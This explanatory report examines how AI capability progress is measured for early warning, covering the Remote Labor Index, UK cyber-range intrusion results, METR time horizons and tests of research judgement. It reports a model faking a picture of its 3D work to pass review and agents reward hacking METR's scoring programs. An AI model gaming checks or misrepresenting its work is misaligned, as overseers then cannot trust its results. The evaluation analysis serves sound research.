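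In October 2025 the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. The developers' paper, *Remote Labor Index*, described this as near the floor, and the United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* presented it as a 97% failure rate that undercut the excitement about AI. Claude Opus 4.6 later held the record at only 4.17%. Then, less than eight months after the benchmark's launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

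Someone checking the score each month would have seen it hardly move for months, then climb by more and more points at a time. But the record doubled roughly every three months, both before and after Fable 5. On a logarithmic scale, it would have looked close to a straight line, although a line that began with six projects would have been hard to trust.

Some of the rise came from a change in the test. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newer models a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it accepted them. It is unclear from the scores how much of the gain over Opus 4.6 came from these changes. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same environment, but its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

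The pass mark also hid some progress. In one project, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than the ones earlier AI models made, but still not good enough for a professional to deliver, so it also counted as a failure.

The choice of judge can make progress look more sudden than it was. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of earlier models' work, as human judges had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. Anyone who relied on the AI judge would have reported a fivefold increase when the true rate had roughly doubled. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model in the right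 software. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

### The UK's simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

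The best model completed 22 steps on average, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Someone who counted only complete attacks, rather than steps, would have seen no progress until April, even though an earlier model was already getting halfway.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the rise from three successes to six was more than chance. But the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that important gains can come from a new version of the same model. An observer who tests only each named release may therefore miss them.

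Progress also outpaced the institute's forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. The two models solved nearly all the longest tasks in the suite, so the institute could not tell exactly how far ahead of the trend they were.

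It then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

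Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The first models to solve it did so every time, so there was no warning from earlier results on that test, though there had been one from The Last Ones about seven months before. Testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result probably overstates how easily the models would break into a similar network in practice.

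The two successful models on Zero Energy still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These measures can still show progress after the success rate reaches 100%.

### Capability has no scale with equal units

Calling any of these rises a leap assumes that people can measure the size of an improvement, which *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues they cannot do. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 21, but exam scores do not work that way. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but is not 50% better. Benchmark scores likewise rank models roughly without measuring the distances between them.

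Converting a score into another measure does not solve this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into a single scale, assumes that each benchmark's score follows the same S-shaped curve as capability rises. Lewis objects that this assumption determines how far apart the models appear, and that a different curve fits the data about equally well. Time horizons have real units, but hours of work are not units of ability. The 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all previous AI research combined.

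Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then keep doubling the time horizon, and the exponential curve would reflect how long people take on hard tasks more than how AI is improving.

The RLI and FrontierMath scores show how much the choice of scale matters. The table compares the first and second parts of each rise. The odds of success are successes divided by failures.

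| Test | Scores | Gain in percentage points | Growth of the score | Growth of the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5%, 38%, 97.6% | 33, then 60 | 7.6 times, then 2.6 times | 12 times, then 66 times |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, 15.8%, 41.3% | 13, then 26 | 6.3 times, then 2.6 times | 7 times, then 4 times |

For both FrontierMath and the RLI, the second part of the rise was larger in percentage points, but the first part was larger as a multiple of the score. In odds, the larger part differed between the two benchmarks. None of these scales is wrong, and the scores alone can't show which one tracks capability.

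Lewis applies the same doubt to the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. Around that time, companies began to release models trained to reason before answering, and evaluators introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer tests separate similar models more sharply, so the same improvement in a model would raise its score more. METR's task suite has a similar transition from very short tasks to longer ones. The two measures might therefore agree because they share a distortion. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because real acceleration could have produced the same data.

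If only the ranking of models by capability is reliable, claims such as "progress sped up in 2026" or "Fable 5.2 was a bigger advance than Fable 5" are unsupported. We can still say that GPT-6 Astra could do something that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. We can also use dates, because stretching the capability scale does not change when a model first passed a given score. FrontierMath scores, for example, went from 13% to 98% in under a year on any scale. The number of models released in between doesn't depend on the scale either, but it is a poor measure of speed, since a company can release one large improvement or divide it into a hundred small ones.

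This is enough to measure warning time, because a government needs to know how many months usually pass between a result that would prompt it to act and the outcome it wants to prepare for, and months are equal units. The warning time depends heavily on which result prompts action. On Tier 4, a government that acted at 13% would have had about eleven months before saturation, and one that waited for 38% would have had about six.

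Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option for broad questions about AI's importance, since people care about wages and unemployment directly. But these measures would give poor early warning about AI research, because they are likely to change only after AI systems are widely used.

### Sudden in ability, in the test or to the public

Sudden progress can mean that the ability changed quickly, that a test score did, or that the public found out all at once. Zero Energy's score changed suddenly. How quickly the ability changed is much less clear, because there are no results from versions between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra might have been a large advance, or GPT-5.6 Sol might already have been getting about halfway through, as Opus 4.6 did on The Last Ones.

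Wherever finer measures exist in these cases, they moved before the headline score did. Small models gave more probability to the right answers before they got any right, and models had collectively solved more Tier 4 problems than the best single run did. This is some evidence that abilities usually grow more gradually than pass/fail scores suggest. Real jumps are still possible, because a new training method can suddenly raise even a fine-grained score, as happened with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

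How sudden progress seems to the public depends on when someone runs a test and how widely people hear about it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the Zero Energy results came out in December, so the model had the ability for more than two months before the public saw this evidence. Someone who read in 2025 that AI fails at 97% of remote work, and next heard about the RLI in November 2026, would have seen a jump that a regular reader of the leaderboard did not.

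Publicity can also make a modest lead look like a sudden jump. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes. On the institute's expert-level tasks, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives success rates of 71% for GPT-5.5, 69% for Mythos Preview, 52% for GPT-5.4 and 49% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they were already succeeding about half the time. The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence about when the ability arrived, because a rival catching up soon afterwards does not make the first model's advance any smaller.

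### How far the pattern extends to research judgement

All three tests are easier to score than a choice of research direction. FrontierMath problems have definite answers, and an attacker either controls the network or does not. Companies can train their models on similar tasks, so a fast rise in these scores is weak evidence of progress on skills that nobody knows how to reward.

Zero Energy comes closer to research than the other two in one respect. The institute reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier networks. Designing informative experiments is part of research judgement. But the network responded to each attempt immediately, and the models did not have to decide whether the goal was worth pursuing.

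The RLI is better evidence that progress extends beyond work a computer can grade, because people judge the results and many projects involve design. Still, each agent receives a written brief and the files it needs, and writing the brief is often the hardest part for a researcher. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI and two similar tests and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

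A comparable test of research judgement would also produce fewer intermediate scores. The RLI's human judges can compare an agent's finished animation with a professional's soon after receiving it. Judges of a research programme might need months of follow-up experiments to assess each decision, so they could mark only a few decisions for each model. The company might release several more models before they finished, and the next published score could be much higher even if judgement had improved only a little with each release.

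## What do timed task evaluations show, and where do they stop?

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But its estimates are least precise for the strongest models, which matter most for early warning.

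### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six take a person less than a minute, including one that involves picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. The last seven are machine-learning engineering problems that METR set at eight hours each.

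METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI agents and are asked to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

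Next, METR runs each model on each task six to eight times, inside software that lets the model issue commands and edit files. A scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), slightly rearranged, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

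This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The odds fall 16-fold as the tasks become 16 times longer, so *β* is 1. The odds are even at four hours, so that is the 50% horizon, *h*. The 80% horizon is one hour. The table compares this agent with one that has the same 50% horizon but a shallower curve.

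| Task length | Success if *β* = 1 | Success if *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% |

The second agent's 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. Two models with the same headline number can therefore differ a lot in how much a company could rely on them.

### From one hour to 27 hours

METR has published three main sets of results. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best model of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

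| Results | Tasks | Longest 50% horizon reported | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | about 50 minutes | 7 months, since 2019 | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 228 | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 131 days, since 2023 | 7 times |
| November 2026 | new, harder tasks added | up to 27 hours | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Progress has probably sped up less than the table suggests. METR found in January that the doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months on the new suite. Counting only models released since 2024, it was 89 days, shorter than the 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November. Much of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of starting year. Comparing the first and last horizons gives only a rough check, because they come from different tasks. The horizon rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours, or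 five doublings, in the 20 months between the two reports, which is one doubling every four months.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. For the January version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53, and moved its tests to new software. Its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because of the new tasks. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

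The November tasks differ more from the original ones. According to Newsroom America, some take people far longer, by METR's estimate, and others are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, may stay informative for longer than pass-or-fail ones, because a better solution can earn a better score even after every model has reached the pass mark.

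### Why the estimates blur near the top

A model's 50% point is easy to locate when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that point. By early 2026, few longer tasks were left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours long, so the upper end of that interval depends on extending the curve well beyond the data.

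The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model passes half of them and the tasks are independent, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. With a slope *β* of 0.6, roughly what Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply, that range is wide enough to move the horizon by a factor of more than three in either direction. In practice, results on shorter tasks narrow the range somewhat, while similarities between tasks widen it, because a model that fails one task often fails others like it.

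METR's estimate of the best model's horizon became much less precise within a single generation. In January, the interval for Opus 4.5 was about 2.8 to 12.2 hours, or about two doublings. The later interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate.

METR could compare Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 more precisely than it could measure either one's horizon, because both models attempted the same tasks. The intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, so they overstate the uncertainty about which model was better.

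METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated by February. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Above that level, the suite could still show that a model was strong, but it could not distinguish a model that could handle a few days' work from one that could handle several weeks' work.

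### What longer tasks cost

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Writing and testing the tasks would cost extra.

For comparison, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A hundred attempts at the new tasks would take longer than that. Failed attempts would add more hours, since only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. At that rate, collecting two successful attempts per task would take over 6,000 hours in total.

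The new tasks might not stay above the best models for long, either. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 32 within about a month. METR would then need even longer tasks to see where success rates fall. Timing 100 attempts at month-long tasks, at 167 working hours each, would take 16,700 hours. Each time horizons double, timing people on the same number of tasks at that length takes twice as many hours.

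METR has mostly estimated how long the hardest tasks would take people. In the January suite, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 29% of task lengths across the whole suite as expert values.

Both these estimates and human times are rough. On tasks that had both, METR found that about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of three. A task estimated at ten hours could easily take three or thirty. The longest tasks on the list are also especially likely to have been overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This would make the horizons of the best models look too long.

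An evaluator could infer how hard each task is from which models solve it, instead of timing people. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this, but its scores have no everyday meaning, whereas anyone can understand "a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours".

### How much depends on the analysis

METR also tested how much its estimates depend on its statistical choices. The table shows how different choices affected the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, or the estimates for recent models in general.

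| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | falls from 12 to 9 hours | nearly doubles, to over 2 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | up to twice as long |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | falls to about 7 hours | usually lower |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | little change |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0 to 50% |

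The first result is strange because a model with a better record gets a shorter horizon. The standard curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point up and the 80% point down, so occasional failures on trivial tasks change the estimate for tasks that take a day.

The gap between public and private tasks could mean that the model had seen the answers in training. Opus 4.6's advantage came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning engineering tasks. It passed 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, where Opus 4.5 had passed 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate because Opus 4.6 did well on optimisation work in general. Even so, four tasks account for most of the nearly five-hour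 difference.

Most of these corrections lower the 50% horizon, but at least one raises it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for people who tried a task and failed, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Their failures suggest that the task is harder than the successful times imply. METR found that reasonable choices generally kept its estimates within their wide intervals, and that the choice of tasks in the suite was the biggest source of uncertainty.

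The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the November growth rate, a factor of 2.3 would move the date when models reach any given horizon a little over four months earlier or later.

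An error that grows with task length would change the trend itself. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and that outsiders lack the data to check. If those people finished faster than the others would have, METR would have underestimated the lengths of the longest tasks, and therefore recent growth. Overestimating those lengths would have the opposite effect.

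A doubling of the time horizon can also require different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took them 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about an hour, so models moved through this range between 2023 and early 2025. This supports Lewis's suspicion that the tests exaggerated the acceleration of 2024. The effect doesn't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rose fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes.

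### Tidy tasks and newcomers

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, which few real jobs do. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy tasks, although all of these tasks had automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues designed these checks to detect large differences, and could not rule out meaningfully slower progress on real software jobs.

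The human times also come from people who are new to the project. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the code about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. METR accepts this and recommends reading its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

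The day after the November update, Naam (2026) published a harsher criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

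These METR-style horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, which adds further uncertainty. The human standard could also explain much of the gap. If the companies' figures refer to the time their own experienced staff would need, a 5- to 18-fold difference would be expected, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Messier work could plausibly account for the rest. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

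Naam also argues that the gap between the benchmark and ordinary company work is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If that continued, METR's growth rate would be a poor guide to research inside companies, whereas a constant gap would mean only that ordinary company work lags behind the benchmark. But four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, especially when one side of the comparison is an extrapolation.

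### Succeeding half the time

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Critics object to 50% as the headline figure because a company would hardly give an important job to an employee who failed half the time. But a company that could tell these groups of tasks apart could safely hand over the first group.

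METR also publishes 80% horizons, which were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons in the original study. A measurement at 99% would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin it. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike.

Even then, a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would mean a delay of 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the latest rate, and a wider gap would mean a longer delay. The gap for Opus 4.6 was roughly tenfold, probably because of the curve used to estimate the horizons. METR's first alternative analysis gives a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of just over 2 hours, which is a gap of about fourfold.

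### Cheating, weak set-ups and missing models

METR will overestimate a model's time horizon if it counts attempts that only seem to succeed. In reward hacking, an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR flags suspicious attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before it publishes a result. It also revised or removed some tasks for the January suite because they were too easy to cheat on. These checks should catch crude cheating, but they depend on reviewers recognising a trick, which probably gets harder as models improve.

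If a test set-up fails to bring out what a model can do, a problem called poor elicitation, the measured time horizon will be too short. METR tries different agent software on a separate set of practice tasks and checks whether the model had a large enough text budget. The choice of software seems to matter only moderately. When METR moved five models from its old system to its new one and ran them on the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system. All the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals.

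For early warning, missing models may be a bigger problem than either of these. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to complete a set of measurements, and it doesn't measure every release. In May 2026 its page had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR warned readers there not to treat the results as a complete record of the most capable models. The November update also covers only public models, so a company could be using a considerably stronger internal model for its research without any change in the published record.

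### What a horizon says about AI research

The horizon is most informative about engineering. METR's typical multi-hour task is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. AI researchers spend much of their day on similar work. An AI system with a 27-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled newcomer 27 hours, or just over three working days, if it had clear instructions and an automatic check. That is good evidence that companies can hand large pieces of prototyping, debugging and performance work to AI.

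The time horizon is less informative about how much faster research would go. It doesn't account for cost or for how long the AI takes, although METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also still count as one-hour tasks, because a company could give each to a different agent. A model with a modest horizon could therefore do a lot of useful work for a lab that needed many small experiments. If a shortage of chips were holding up a lab's experiments, a longer horizon might help little.

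The horizon doesn't measure most of the work that comes before and after a well-defined task. Before an agent starts, someone at METR chooses the problem, collects the files, writes the instructions and decides what counts as success. In a real project, a researcher has to do all of this and then work out what an unclear result means.

Adding longer tasks would not fill this gap, because some of the hardest research decisions take little time. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update also included some tasks that call for judgement.

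## Can research judgement be tested directly?

Several groups have tested research judgement directly, and models did worse than people on most of their tests. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations and grade philosophical arguments. Other researchers have asked models to choose between research proposals, predict which of two ideas would work better, or carry out a whole project. The tests differ most in whether the right answer comes from expert opinion, which is available immediately but may be wrong, or from experimental results, which are more reliable but require running the experiments first.

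### Designing an evaluation

To design a good evaluation, a researcher has to decide which ability is worth measuring, find tasks that need it, and foresee how a model could score well without it. METR asked models to design evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

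Both statements can be true, because a design may be worth discussing and still need so much work that nobody would use it. Calling the designs "borderline useful" would go too far, because Newsroom America does not explain what the bar measures. It also does not give the number of designs or any scores for designs by people. Plenty of first drafts by human researchers are probably useless too. The models' designs weren't good enough for METR, but it is unclear how far the models are behind METR's staff.

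The ratings are more helpful for early warning than the count of useful designs. There was still no useful design in November 2026, but the people scoring the designs had seen a clear improvement within a year. Still, two verbal ratings are weak evidence of a trend. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Grading arguments

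In METR's other test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The dataset was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used two months earlier to evaluate Opus 5.5.

Each item in LMCA pairs a text defending a position, for example in decision theory or AI safety, with a critique of it. Experts rate how central the disputed point is, how well the attack succeeds, whether the claims are correct, how clear the critique is, and how much of it is irrelevant (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026). Graders often reward polish, and separate ratings help with this because an elegant critique of a side issue can score high on clarity and low on centrality.

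Experts may never agree on the right theory of decision-making, but they can recognise a bad argument about it. Researchers use a similar skill when they decide whether an objection to a planned experiment matters.

The first version had 951 rated critiques. Epoch AI describes a larger version with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. It scores a model by how closely its overall ratings correlate with the experts'. Those totals imply that more than half of the arguments have only one rating. On these, a model loses marks for disagreeing with that one expert, even if most other experts would agree with the model.

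In its developers' tests, scores on LMCA rose with models' general capabilities. This is some evidence that judgement improves gradually alongside other capabilities, though the developers tested only a few models. If the pattern holds, LMCA may add little to what a general capability index already shows.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a decision closer to a research lead's job. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in the comparison and the scores differed by at least two points.

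The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. The team estimated that another researcher would do so in 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Unlike the LMCA results, these results suggest that judgement can lag behind other abilities.

Fable 5's score rose with reasoning time, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It also scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how well each one answered it, though a proposal that answers its question well can still be a poor use of a month.

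The researchers' disagreement may be the most important result. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%, and the final selection raised it to 77%. The 92 pairs are therefore unusually clear cases. For more typical choices, experts may agree too rarely for their opinions to serve as an answer key.

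Agreement is also a poor way to recognise a model that is better than the experts. Suppose each researcher independently shares the majority view 87% of the time. Two researchers would then agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). A model that always predicted the majority view would agree with a researcher 87% of the time and appear to beat people, even though it only repeated what most researchers already thought. If a model gave the right answer where the majority was wrong, its score would fall.

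TASTE is too small to track modest progress. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. By a standard calculation, an evaluator would need roughly 1,500 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65%.

One way to get more data is to use citations. *TastyBench* gave models summaries of papers and asked which would collect citations faster. Models did badly, but the developers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for good research. A paper may collect them because its topic is fashionable or because other researchers need its dataset. Citations also take time to build up, and by then a new model's training data may include both the paper and the work that cites it.

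### Predicting which idea will work

Checking predictions against experimental results tests research judgement without relying on opinions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues as early evidence that AI can sometimes predict results better than experts. In that study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues took pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs all came from papers published after their base model's training data ended.

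The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers. It chose correctly 77% of the time. It scored 64% on ideas about language processing, where human experts scored 49%, and 64% on unpublished ideas. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing.

The experts did no better than guessing either, so beating them was easier than it sounds. Real research leads also work with more than a short description. They can question the person who proposed the idea, look at early results and stop a project that is going badly.

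The effect of the extra training is more worrying for anyone hoping for early warning. Ordinary models showed no ability on this task, but training on a few thousand past comparisons produced useful ability. AI companies have their own records of experiments, including many unpublished failures. A company that trained a model on those records might quickly improve the model's judgement, with no earlier sign in tests of public models.

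Even imperfect predictions could be valuable. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a model screens ideas before a team tests them. The table shows how the team's success rate would change with the model's accuracy, assuming the model is equally accurate on good and bad ideas.

| Ideas the model judges correctly | Approved ideas that work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 77% | 27% |
| 90% | 50% |

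At 77% accuracy, the team's experiments would succeed almost three times as often as before, but the model would reject nearly a quarter of the good ideas. A lab without enough chips to test all its ideas might accept that loss. So predictions could speed up research even while people still come up with every idea.

### Whole research projects

Testing whole projects avoids having to isolate judgement, but it makes failures harder to explain. An agent may fail because it chose a bad idea or because it wrote bad code.

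RE-Bench, which METR launched in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours in total for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found quick gains but used extra time poorly. Public models now usually match or beat skilled people on such tasks, so this kind of test can no longer measure much further improvement.

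In OpenAI's 2025 PaperBench, agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with the work divided into 8,316 requirements. The best agent at launch earned 21% of the available credit. Partial credit makes the test more sensitive, but each paper supplies the idea, the experiment and the expected result, so good scores are mainly evidence of an ability to carry out a plan. The similar reproduction test that Anthropic describes has already saturated.

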